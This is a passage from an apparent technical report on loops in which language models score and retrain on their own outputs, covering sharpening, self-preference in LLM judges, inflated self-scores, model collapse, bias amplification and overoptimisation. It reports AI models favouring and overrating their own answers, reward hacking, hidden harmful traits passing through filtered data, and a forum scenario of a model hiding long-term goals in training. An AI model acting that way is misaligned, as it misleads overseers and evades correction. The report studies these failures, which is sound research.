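The size of the gap depended heavily on the task. On a set of factual questions, Qwen-2 models from half a billion to 72 billion parameters all had gaps below 1 point, although the largest answered 41% correctly. A model that has not learned a fact has little to check an answer against. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking is far easier than solving, the 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% and had a gap of 17 points. The smaller Qwen-2 models had gaps near zero even on sudoku, apparently because checking a grid also takes some reasoning. Applying the odds formula to the largest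 model's overall figures gives a t/f of about 3.6 for sudoku and 1.01 for the factual questions.

For school mathematics, almost no scoring method gave the smallest models a useful gap. Under the better methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in a model's original training. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size at which a gap first appears may be different now. Combining scorers often helped. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, two methods had gaps of 5.3 and 2.8 points separately, and requiring an answer to pass both gave a gap of 7.7 points.

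Over repeated rounds, the gap fell nearly to zero after two or three, at about the same rate for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. In the simple model, the gap is

p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f),

which can vanish in two ways. Either the scorer no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, so t equals f, or the model answers each question the same way every time, so p is 0 or 1 and there is nothing to choose between. Song and colleagues found signs of lost variety. They tracked pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is correct. After more rounds it rose for small k but fell for large k. The models had become more reliable on many questions and had lost rare correct answers on others, possibly because they settled on wrong ones.

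### Both cycles in one loop

For example, a loop can score each answer by how likely the model was to write it. Suppose each question has two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and each round squares their probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. An answer with a probability of 0.6 rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69, and the other answer falls from 0.4 to about 0.31.

In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, the model starts with a probability of 0.6 for the right answer on 70 questions and 0.4 on the other 30.

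| Rounds | Right answer, 70 questions | Right answer, 30 questions | Average accuracy | Accuracy of a large majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

After two rounds, average accuracy has risen from 0.54 to 0.63, so by that measure the loop is improving the model. But on 30 of the questions the model is becoming fixed on the wrong answer, and it becomes exactly as confident in those 30 wrong answers as in the 70 right ones. At the start, ten attempts at one of the 30 questions would almost certainly include a right answer. After three rounds, the chance is about 32%.

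In the odds formula, t/f is 1.5 for the 70 questions and two-thirds for the 30 in the first round. Squaring moves the ratio further from 1 each time, so in the second round it is 2.25 for the 70 and 0.44 for the 30. Whether average accuracy rises or falls therefore depends on how many questions are in each group. With 30 questions at 0.6 and 70 at 0.4, the same procedure would lower average accuracy from 0.46 to 0.37 in two rounds.

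Training on a majority vote, as in the 2022 experiment with PaLM, has the same tipping point. *Co-RL* (2026) proves this for reinforcement learning that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Training raises the probability of the correct answer when it is above one half and lowers it when it is below. At exactly one half the probability stays the same, but any small deviation grows. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) extends the point to other rewards that a model derives from its own outputs. These rewards all tend to concentrate probability on what the model already favoured, which helps if its initial confidence correlates with correctness and reinforces its errors if it doesn't.

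Voting can also help or hurt without any training. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) explains that, for questions with two possible answers, adding votes can help on some questions and hurt on others, so overall accuracy may rise at first and then fall.

### Sharpening

Squaring is what a standard update does in one special case. The reinforcement learning described earlier, with a penalty for moving away from the old model, multiplies each answer's probability P by exp(score/β). If the score is log P, the model's own log probability for the whole answer, then exp(log P/β) equals P^(1/β), and the new probabilities are proportional to

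P^(1 + 1/β).

With β = 1 this is the square, and a smaller β gives a higher power. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call any such process sharpening: it moves a model towards the answers that it scores most highly itself. (This is not the Huang of the 2022 or the 2023 study.)

A self-evaluation loop may improve a model by drawing out knowledge that the model already contains but that is hard to get out. The data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies that the model can't create new information about the right answers by processing its own outputs. However, while a model can easily compute the probability of a given answer, finding the most probable of all possible answers can be extremely hard.

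For example, a model might start its answer with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time. After A there are four equally likely endings, so each complete answer has a probability of 15%. After B there is only one ending, so that answer has a probability of 40%. A model that always takes the most likely next word starts with A and misses the most likely answer. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers and rescaling them to add up to 100% raises the B answer to 64%, so the word-by-word method then finds it. This method always finds the most likely answer when that answer has more than half of the probability.

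Huang and colleagues tested whether a model's most probable answer is also a good one. Using seven models and six tasks, they generated up to 50 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest probability. This beat a single random answer for every model and task they tried, and it often beat the word-by-word method. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 answers. Accuracy sometimes fell as the number of answers grew. In some of these cases, the model was too weak for its probabilities to be a useful guide to correctness. In others, the method picked short answers, which tend to have higher probabilities, and so lost the written reasoning that the model needed.

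The researchers then fine-tuned models on the most probable of their 50 answers. The gains below are relative to the original model's accuracy with the word-by-word method.

| Model | Task | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phi3.5-Mini | MATH (harder mathematics problems) | 19.2% |
| Phi3.5-Mini | ProntoQA (true-or-false logic) | 12.5% |
| Phi3.5-Mini | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 8.9% |

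The researchers chose pairs of model and task that had already looked promising and reported the best version from each training run, so a typical run would probably gain less. But the experiment shows that a model can learn to give in one attempt the kind of answer it would otherwise have to pick from 50 attempts.

Sharpening by sampling works only if the best-scoring answer turns up in the sample. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient. For each question, they divide 1 by the probability of the model's most likely answer, then average the results over all questions. If that probability is 1% on every question, the coefficient is 100, and the model needs about 100 attempts on average to produce the answer once. They prove that in the worst case, any sampling-based method needs a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to this coefficient. Fine-tuning on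 the best of many samples comes close to that limit. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid it, but only under further assumptions about the kind of model.

### Guarantees for repeated rounds

Huang and colleagues analysed a single round of sharpening. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to a loop in which each new model scores the next round's answers. The score is again the model's log probability, whereas the self-rewarding model graded its answers in words, so the theory covers a simplified version of that model.

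Their first result is a limit on what one round can achieve. It uses the same coefficient as before, written κ₀ for the starting model. A model that is unsure of its answers has a large κ₀. If its most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 50 steps, for example, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.5% and κ₀ is about 194. They count a round as failing on a question if the new model gives its own favourite answer a probability of one half or less. For some hard problems, whatever the method, the failure rate is at least of the order of

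√(κ₀ · log|Π| / n),

where n is the number of training samples and |Π| is the number of possible models that training chooses from. Halving this limit takes four times as many samples. If κ₀ · log|Π| is as large as n, one round can't reliably succeed on such problems.

After T rounds, the failure rate is at most of the order of

(1 / (γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)].

Failure now means that the favourite answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less. The constant c is the lowest probability that any version of the model assigns to its favourite answer on any question, and γ is the smallest lead, in log probability, of a favourite over the runner-up. Only the second term in the brackets contains κ₀, and with n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, each extra round divides that term by about 3.3. Fu and colleagues conclude that repetition lets a loop overcome a poor starting model, and that this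 is why self-rewarding works.

The formula supports a weaker conclusion. Because c covers every version of the model, including the first, κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c. The second term therefore never exceeds the first, even at the start, and removing it would at most halve the bound. A starting model with low confidence in its outputs also makes c small, and more rounds don't remove that part of the bound.

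The theory also counts a question as a success when the model is confident in its answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In the example with 100 questions, the model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.84 on every question after two rounds. With δ = 0.2, all 100 count as successes, including the 30 on which the favourite is wrong. Fu and colleagues describe the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, but their theorem has no term for the right answer. It guarantees that the model settles on an answer, and a separate assumption is needed to show that the answer is correct.

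### When other questions correct a mistake

The example with 100 questions treats each question separately. A real model answers them all with the same weights, so what it learns from one can change its answer to another.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports a case in which training on a model's own answers improved it. Researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on the majority votes among its answers to mathematics problems, then tested it on 134 difficult problems, almost all absent from the training set. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would explain. Only 4.4% of the majority answers that had been right became wrong. If the model learned each problem independently, training on other problems would have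 corrected none of the 66.

An earlier paper, *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020), describes conditions under which correct labels can repair wrong ones. It studies classifiers that train on pseudo-labels and requires the new classifier to be consistent, which means giving the same label to an image and to slightly altered copies of it.

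Their main condition, expansion, requires any small group of examples from one category to have many neighbours of the same category outside the group. Suppose 10% of all dog photos carry the wrong pseudo-label "cat", and that any group of that size, together with its neighbours, is at least five times as large as the group alone. The mislabelled photos and their neighbours then make up at least 50% of dog photos, so at least 40% of dog photos are correctly labelled neighbours. A consistent classifier that kept "cat" for the mislabelled photos would also have to label their neighbours "cat", contradicting the correct labels on that 40%. Labelling them all "dog" contradicts only the wrong labels on the 10%, so the classifier fits the pseudo-labels best by correcting the mistakes.

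Formally, two examples are neighbours if small alterations can turn them into the same thing. Write N(V) for the set of all neighbours of the examples in V, and Pᵢ for the distribution of examples in category i. The distribution satisfies (a, c)-expansion if

Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min{c · Pᵢ(V), 1}

for every set V with Pᵢ(V) ≤ a. Here c is the expansion factor, 5 in the example. A second condition, separation, requires that small alterations rarely change the true category. Write μ for the share of examples where they do. If the pseudo-labels are wrong on less than a third of each category and c is greater than 3, the best classifier under the researchers' training objective satisfies

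new error ≤ (2/(c − 1)) · old error + (2c/(c − 1)) · μ.

With c = 5, an old error of 10% and μ = 1%, the new error is at most 7.5%. With c = 3, the first factor would be 1, so the formula would not guarantee any improvement.

Expansion fails when mistakes form an isolated group. If a classifier calls every photo of one unusual breed a cat, and small alterations never turn that breed into another, the mislabelled photos have no correctly labelled neighbours that could help correct them. Scattered errors are therefore much easier to repair than a systematic one. Wei and colleagues used an image generator to find correctly classified neighbours near typical mistakes, which suggests that expansion is a realistic assumption for images.

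Nobody has shown that it holds for a language model's answers. The theorem also requires a kind of consistency that most self-evaluation loops don't enforce, although a model may partly meet this requirement anyway by handling similar questions in similar ways. The 13 repaired majorities are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it.

### Adding knowledge or drawing it out

If a loop only sharpens a model, it makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports results of this kind. Between two stages of self-training, a model's single-attempt accuracy on chemical reactions rose by about 13 percentage points, but the share of reactions it solved at least once in nine attempts rose by only about 4 points. For most types of reaction, taking the most common of nine answers from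 the earlier model worked at least as well as taking one answer from the later model. The limit was clearest for a type of reaction that the model initially almost never answered correctly.

A model may also be able to score answers from the start. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) finds that base models come close to an external judge's ratings of several qualities of an answer before they are trained to do so, and that a short period of training is enough to bring out this ability. Even training with an outside measure may not extend what a model can do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) examines models trained with rewards that a program can verify, and concludes that their reasoning stayed within the limits of the base model.

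In the 2022 experiment with PaLM, however, training on the majority vote also made later votes more accurate. This can't happen if each question has two fixed answers and training only sharpens the model's preference between them. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, found the same with CANON, a newer method. The model makes 32 attempts at each problem, and CANON picks the most confident attempt that reaches the majority answer. A frozen copy of the model reads this attempt and predicts each next token in all 32. The model trains to match these predictions without seeing the chosen attempt, much as in context distillation. It learns from every step of every attempt, including attempts that ended in a different answer.

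CANON trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 83 competition problems without an answer key, and raised its accuracy on those problems from 66.0% to 76.5%. Fine-tuning on the winning solutions, as in the PaLM experiment, raised it only to 66.5%. Giving the frozen copy a solution known to be correct, instead of the majority's, raised accuracy only slightly more, to 76.9%. The trained model also improved on other tests, including graduate-level science questions, where its accuracy rose from 43.9% to 48.9%.

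After CANON training, the model solved some problems that it had missed in all 32 earlier attempts. Training may have given the model a new ability, or it may only have made rare successes more common. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 72% chance of missing it 32 times in a row.

The better votes aren't conclusive evidence either, because sharpening alone can reverse a vote. Suppose a model reaches the right answer through one solution with a probability of 30%, and the same wrong answer through seven solutions with a probability of 10% each. The wrong answer wins the vote by 70% to 30%, but squaring the solutions' probabilities and rescaling them gives the right answer 56%. Gkountouras and colleagues say only that their analysis suggests the gains are not purely sharpening. Their other results closely follow the pattern of the 100 questions. The model gained most where the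 majority answer was right but agreement was low, gained almost nothing where the votes were already nearly unanimous, and got worse where agreement on a wrong answer was high. A second round added at most a point, and a third reversed the gain.

Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as knowledge. The solution to a sudoku follows from the puzzle and the rules, so a model that knows the rules can in principle learn, without new information, to solve puzzles it used to fail. The date of an obscure event doesn't follow from anything else the model knows, and the near-zero gaps on factual questions suggest that self-scoring can't supply it. A loop can therefore add skill where a model can work out or check an answer from information it already has, but missing facts have to come from outside the model.

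It is less clear whether a loop can produce new methods of reasoning, because a model might discover one by chance or never try it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) finds problems that a model rarely or never solves in many attempts, adds targeted guidance from a teacher to introduce new methods, and then uses reinforcement learning to make those methods reliable. With Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, this raised both the share of problems solved in one attempt and the share solved at least once in 256 attempts.

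## How shared errors and repeated retraining make a model worse

A loop can damage a model even if nothing rewards the model for exploiting its scorer. The scorer may make the same mistakes as the generator, or repeated training may leave the model with too little variety.

### Output treated as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analysed a basic form of the problem in models that imitate an expert. Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. A model trained on records of the expert learns, correctly, that the opened box contains the prize. If the model then has to choose without information about where the prize is, it has a 50% chance of being right. But it applies the same rule to its own pick and predicts a prize with certainty.

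The rule fails because the expert's choice depended on where the prize was and the model's choice did not. Ortega and colleagues call the result a self-delusion. Their remedy is to treat the model's own choice a as an intervention, written do(a), which leaves the probability of each possible location θ unchanged:

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ).

Only the result of the choice then counts as evidence.

The second example has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The model starts by giving each machine a 20% probability of being the best. If it counts its own pick as evidence, picking a machine multiplies the odds that this machine is the best by 0.6/0.1, or 6. A failure to pay then multiplies the odds by 0.25/0.75, or one third, so they end up doubled. The model therefore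 becomes more confident in a machine each time it picks that machine and gets no payout.

| Failed attempts on one machine | Probability that it is the best, counting own picks as evidence | Probability counting only the results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 67% | 1% |
| 5 | 89% | 0.1% |

Ortega and colleagues simulated a model choosing among machines under two conditions, with three runs of 20 picks for each. When the model counted its own picks as evidence, it settled mostly on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of those two, it chose the same wrong machine 19 times and got five payouts in total. When it counted only the results, it was mostly choosing the best machine by the end of every run.

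The researchers extend the argument to language models. They write that if a model's text enters a training corpus, relearning from that corpus will only confirm the model's biases. Supervised fine-tuning treats a model's own answer exactly like one from a human expert. In a self-evaluation loop, the score has to serve the same purpose as the slot machine's payout, because it is the only new evidence about whether the answer was good. If the scorer has the same faults as the generator, its scores will confirm the generator's errors instead of correcting them.

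The effect is small when the available information already reveals what the expert knew. For example, the question "What is 17 + 25?" contains everything needed to answer it, unlike a question about today's menu at a restaurant.

### Do models prefer their own answers?

A model that scores its own output might also favour text because it wrote it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on summaries of 2,000 news articles. Each model chose the better of two summaries, its own and one by another model or a person. Swapping the order of the two texts reversed 89% of Llama 2's preferences and 25% of GPT-4's, so the researchers averaged the results over both orders.

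The comparisons showed a bias even without human ratings. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both judge soundly, and GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 70% preference over GPT-3.5's, then GPT-3.5 should give its own 30%. For every pair, the two models' preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%, so at least one of them overrated its own work.

When Panickssery and colleagues asked GPT-4 which summary it had written, it was right 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and models that recognised their own text better also preferred it more strongly. The researchers also labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to preferring the summary labelled as their own, but the other set showed no clear change. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation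 doesn't by itself prove that recognition causes the preference.

A good model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. To separate the two explanations, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual questions and code, where a program can check the answers. Eleven models compared their answers with those of seven others. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, when the largest Qwen2.5 model voted for its own answer, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still voted for itself 86% of the time.

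Both figures can be true because a strong model is usually right when it disagrees with a weaker one. Suppose they disagree on 100 questions and the stronger model is right on 95 of them. If it always chooses its own answer, 95% of its choices are correct, but it misses all five of its mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that stronger models tended to favour their own wrong answers more often than weaker models did. Reasoning at length before the verdict reduced the problem.

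A judge may also vote for its own wrong answer because it can't solve the question and has to guess. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, its vote didn't depend on who wrote the answer. They measure self-preference as the probability of a vote for the judge's own answer minus the probability of a vote for the replacement.

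| Judge | Task | Probability of a vote for its own worse answer | Difference from the replacement (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Reading comprehension | 33.5% | −7.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Reading comprehension | 35.3% | +6.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Open-ended requests | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Open-ended requests | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Open-ended requests | 22.3% | +11.9 |
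| Gemma 2, 9 billion | Open-ended requests | 43.5% | +22.9 |

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies in this way, including the two just described, and only about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant. Some self-preference is real, but uncertainty explains much of what earlier studies measured. On open-ended requests, larger Qwen models voted for their own worse answers less often than smaller ones, but a larger share of that tendency was specific to their own text. Other language models decided which answers to these requests were worse, so the figures also depend on their judgement.

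Accepting a wrong answer harms the loop whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the model favors its own text, having a different model of similar ability score the answers would remove that bias. This would help much less if the questions are too hard for both models.

Self-preference does harm when the loop keeps every answer above a fixed score, or when the scorer chooses between the model's text and human text. If all eight candidates come from one model, a preference that raises every score equally doesn't change their ranking. *Model Autophagy Analysis to Explicate Self-consumption within Human-AI Interactions* (Yang, Ali and colleagues, 2024) found that models tended to overrate their own answers and underrate human ones. A model that filters a mixed dataset could therefore gradually remove the human writing from it.

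### Higher scores for the same quality

A small bias in the scorer can grow when a loop repeatedly selects whatever it scores highest. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Perils of Self-Feedback*, asked models to translate sentences into English, list the errors in their translations and revise them, for ten rounds. A revision replaced the previous version only if the model gave it a better score. The researchers defined bias as the average of

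self-score − outside score,

which is this report's grade inflation. Scores ran from 0 for a perfect translation down to −25. They also measured skewness, which is 0 when the scorer's errors are spread evenly in both directions and 1 when they are all the same size and in the same direction.

An automatic measure supplied most of the outside scores, and a graduate student also rated translations from Yoruba before and after the ten rounds:

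| Model | Bias before revision | Bias after ten rounds | Skewness before | Skewness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 | 0.452 | 0.692 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.803 | 0.885 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 | 0.455 | 0.766 |

The student found no measurable improvement in any model's translations, although the models' own scores for them rose. This can happen because the acceptance rule keeps a revision that scores higher, whether it is better or the model overrates it. The revised texts did become more fluent and easier to understand according to a separate automatic measure, so the higher scores may have reflected better style rather than better translation.

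A model can also improve while its bias grows. In another task, the models had to write a text that used about 30 given words. GPT-3.5 included all of them about 2% of the time at first and about 20% by the fifth revision. Its estimate of its own progress rose much faster, and its real progress levelled off after the fifth revision.

Xu and colleagues also examined the selection step of self-rewarding training. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the bias rose from 8.75 for a single translation to 20.9 for the best of 32. A larger set of candidates gave the scorer more chances to overrate one, as with some of Anthropic's preference models. They report that larger models and accurate outside feedback both reduced the bias, and that with these, revision could improve the actual results.

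### Confident mistakes

The ten rounds of revision left the models' weights unchanged. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when similar errors affect the reward in reinforcement learning, which does change the weights. In their main examples, the reward comes from agreement among the model's own attempts, so a confident mistake earns a high reward and training reinforces it.

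The paper, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, measures this process in three ways. Write r for the reward used in training, r* for the correct reward (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one), and r̃ for the reward that the model's own attempts would produce by themselves. Then

noise = average of |r − r*|,

coupling = 1 − average of |r − r̃|,

skew = U/O − p/(1 − p).

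U is the average amount by which rewards fall short of the correct ones, O is the average amount by which they exceed them, and p is the share of attempts that are right. If reward errors affected right and wrong attempts equally often, U/O would equal p/(1 − p) and the skew would be zero. A negative skew means the rewards lean towards overrating.

For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of two questions, and an attempt earns 1 if it agrees with the majority and 0 otherwise. On the first question, nine attempts are right, so every reward is correct. On the second, seven attempts give the same wrong answer and three are right, so every reward is incorrect. The noise over all 20 attempts is 0.5, and the coupling is 1 because only the model's own votes set the reward. Three attempts get too little reward and seven get too much, so U/O is 0.43. Since 12 attempts are right and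 8 are wrong, p/(1 − p) is 1.5, and the skew is about −1.1.

To test the effect of each quantity separately, Tan and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic and added errors to the correct rewards. More noise slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy, and enough of it made training collapse. At the same noise level, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones, because an undeserved reward pushes the model towards a mistake, while a missing one only weakens the push towards a correct answer. Strong coupling amplified correct updates when the majority was right and incorrect ones when it was wrong, as repeated squaring did in the earlier two-answer example.

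Their remedy uses two models by default, each of which makes half the attempts. The method first combines the votes. It then sets the reward between the answer's share of the votes and the all-or-nothing result:

r = (1 − α) · share + α · (1 if the answer has the majority, otherwise 0),

where α is roughly how confident the two models are together in the majority answer. If that answer has 60% of the votes and α is 0.6, it earns 0.84, and a rival with the other 40% earns 0.16. A plain majority vote would give them 1 and 0. The method also trains on fewer of the majority's attempts when confidence is low. Each model learns from a different part of the question set, which keeps the two from becoming too similar, and the researchers finally merge their weights into a single model.

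They compared the rewards by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics:

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy on six tests | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| A language model as judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Best earlier self-rewarding method | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Two models, with the adjusted reward | 37.5% | 52.8% |
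| Answer key | 38.9% | 55.5% |

The combined method achieved most of the benefit of training with an answer key, and its rewards followed the models' mistakes much less closely. However, its two models start from the same base, so a mistake that both already make consistently will still win the combined vote. Training on a judge's verdicts roughly halved the model's accuracy. All the methods without an answer key reduced the share of problems the model could solve at least once in eight attempts, even when average accuracy rose.

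### Collapse

Retraining a model on its own output can damage it even if nothing scores that output. Herel and Mikolov (2024), in *Collapse of Self-Trained Language Models*, had GPT-2 write a short text, trained it on that text and repeated the process for up to 1,000 updates. The model became better at predicting its own writing and worse at predicting Wikipedia articles. In one run, it was repeating a few sentences about a "final" release after 100 updates, and it was producing only repetition when the run stopped at update 133. Larger versions of GPT-2 collapsed sooner, as did models whose weights changed more at each update.

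The sampling temperature probably contributed to the collapse. Herel and Mikolov used 0.8, which makes likely words even more likely. If a model gives two words probabilities of 60% and 40%, and in each round samples at that temperature and learns to imitate the samples exactly, the first word's probability rises to about 98% after ten rounds. Their setup was also unusually harsh, because each update used a single text and no human writing.

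A model can lose variety even when sampling at a temperature of 1, because a finite sample leaves out some rare content. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a model mainly on the output of the previous one. The models first lost rare content and later produced text that bore little resemblance to the original data. Keeping some of the original data made the decline much milder.

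Suppose a phrase appears in 10% of 1,000 human texts. A model learns that rate exactly and writes 1,000 new texts, the next model learns the rate in those, and so on. In each round, chance moves the rate by about 1 percentage point. If each new set of texts replaces the last, the shifts accumulate, and after 100 rounds the rate has a standard deviation of about 9 points across runs. In some runs the phrase disappears, and no later model can learn it.

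Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers have no reason to discard their earlier data. If they add each new set to the old ones, the first set of model-written texts makes up half of the data when it is added, the second a third and the third a quarter. The random shifts shrink accordingly, and in the example the standard deviation stays below 1 point no matter how many rounds follow. For linear regression, they proved that the error keeps growing when new data replaces old, but stays below a fixed limit when the data accumulates. They also found that accumulation prevented collapse in experiments with language models and other generators.

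Their result shows that repeated training on model output doesn't have to end in collapse when the human data stays in the training set, though it doesn't guarantee that the model improves. A self-evaluation loop that lets a biased scorer filter the whole set might remove the human data.

### When retraining exaggerates a bias

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, asked how much human data is needed to keep a bias under control. They considered photos of healthcare workers in which nothing shows whether the person is a doctor or a nurse. If two-thirds of the photos are labeled "nurse", a classifier that always gives the most likely label will label every new photo "nurse". Doubling the dataset with photos it has labeled raises the share of "nurse" labels to 83%. A classifier that draws its labels at random in the original proportions would keep the share at 67%.

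Let δ be the most that a training procedure exaggerates a bias in one pass. If each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the model, then under their assumptions the total exaggeration never exceeds

δ · (m + k)/m.

The limit is 2δ if people label half of the new examples and 5δ if they label a fifth. If they label none, m is zero and the formula gives no limit.

In one experiment, an image model identified activities and the people doing them. For activities that the data associated with women, 70% of the correct labels were female, but the first model predicted female 90% of the time. After 16 rounds in which the model labelled 80% of the new data, it predicted female 97% of the time. For activities that the data associated with men, the share of female predictions fell. In another experiment, on classifying images of animals and objects, the model's excess predictions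 of "dog" grew slightly during the loop, but overall accuracy rose because the additional data helped with everything else.

The language experiment compared two ways for GPT-2 to write continuations. One drew words at random from the likelier options, and the other, called beam search, looked for the most probable text. The researchers counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. The average number per text rose only from 0.4 to 0.6 with random sampling, but from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The beam search increase exceeded the formula's limit because beam search does not satisfy the formula's assumptions. With beam search, the rate of toxic text fell from 14.5% to 11.5%, further below the 23% rate in human texts. The feedback made the text less toxic by exaggerating the model's initial departure from human writing.

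A self-evaluation loop resembles beam search more than random sampling because it keeps some outputs and rejects others. Sampling outputs in their original proportions would keep the model's biases stable, but also its rate of wrong answers. To improve the model, the loop has to change what the model writes, and an unsound scorer will change it in the wrong direction.

A model that serves one group poorly may also lose those users, who then contribute less of the data for the next version. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) simulated this feedback loop on three tasks in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*. It increased what they call preference bias but decreased disparate bias. Selecting the model's outputs with a reward helped reduce the bias, so the result again depends on the quality of the scorer.

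### Traits that a filter can't see

A scorer can reject an answer only for faults it can detect. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything visibly connected to the trait and fine-tuned another copy of the same base model on the rest. The copy acquired the trait, and harmful tendencies could spread in the same way. Transfer generally failed when the two models had different base models.

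Shared starting weights help to explain the result. Suppose both models start with weights θ, and acquiring the trait changes the teacher's weights to θ + Δ. For a small change, the two models' outputs on a given input differ by about JΔ, where J describes how the outputs respond to the weights. A small training step of size η that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

ηJᵀJΔ.

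This movement's component in the teacher's direction is proportional to ‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. Learning to imitate the teacher on number sequences can therefore also move the student towards the teacher's other traits. A model with different starting weights has a different J, so the argument no longer applies.

The models in a self-evaluation loop often share a base model, which is the condition for traits to transfer between them. Even when a procedure restarts from the original model in each round, as STaR does, training data that looks clean might bring back some of the traits the restart removed. If training continues from the latest version instead, the model keeps that version's traits without any transfer.

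An early post on the forum LessWrong, *Model-driven feedback could amplify alignment failures*, warned that fine-tuning a model on its own outputs could worsen its faults in both ability and alignment (how well its behaviour fits its developers' intentions). In the worst case it describes, a model with long-term goals would recognise that it was in training and hide them, and a model that wrote critiques could pass its goals to the model whose outputs it critiqued. The post recommended keeping people central to the feedback, with models helping them notice flaws. It acknowledged that experiments on language models had so far found more benefit than harm.

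The later experiments support the warning more strongly for ability than for alignment. On mathematics problems, many rounds of self-rewarding training have strengthened confident mistakes, as answer keys confirmed. For alignment, the work on hidden traits shows that a harmful tendency can pass to another model despite filtering, but not that it grows stronger with each round. The 2026 experiments at Anthropic point to a more ordinary failure, in which selecting responses with a preference model did little to correct Claude's misconduct, probably because the preference model was similarly poor at judging how to behave in those situations.

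## What happens when the model is trained to raise its score

A scorer's faults can cause errors in a loop even without strong pressure to raise the score. Selecting or training hard for a high score makes those faults matter more, because the highest-scoring answers include the ones that the scorer overrates most. Past some point, a higher score no longer means a better answer, which researchers call overoptimisation. They use the term reward hacking when a model learns to earn a high reward without doing the task well. Neither requires a model to judge itself, and two studies from 2021 found the problem with scorers that were separate models.

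### Choosing from more and more answers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a model to recognise correct solutions to school mathematics problems. They worked at OpenAI with versions of GPT-3, and they commissioned the 8,500 problems of GSM8K for the purpose. They built the scorer, which they call a verifier, in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a generator on human-written solutions, for only two passes through the training set.
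2. Have it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and label a solution correct if its final answer matches the key.
3. Train the verifier to predict these labels.

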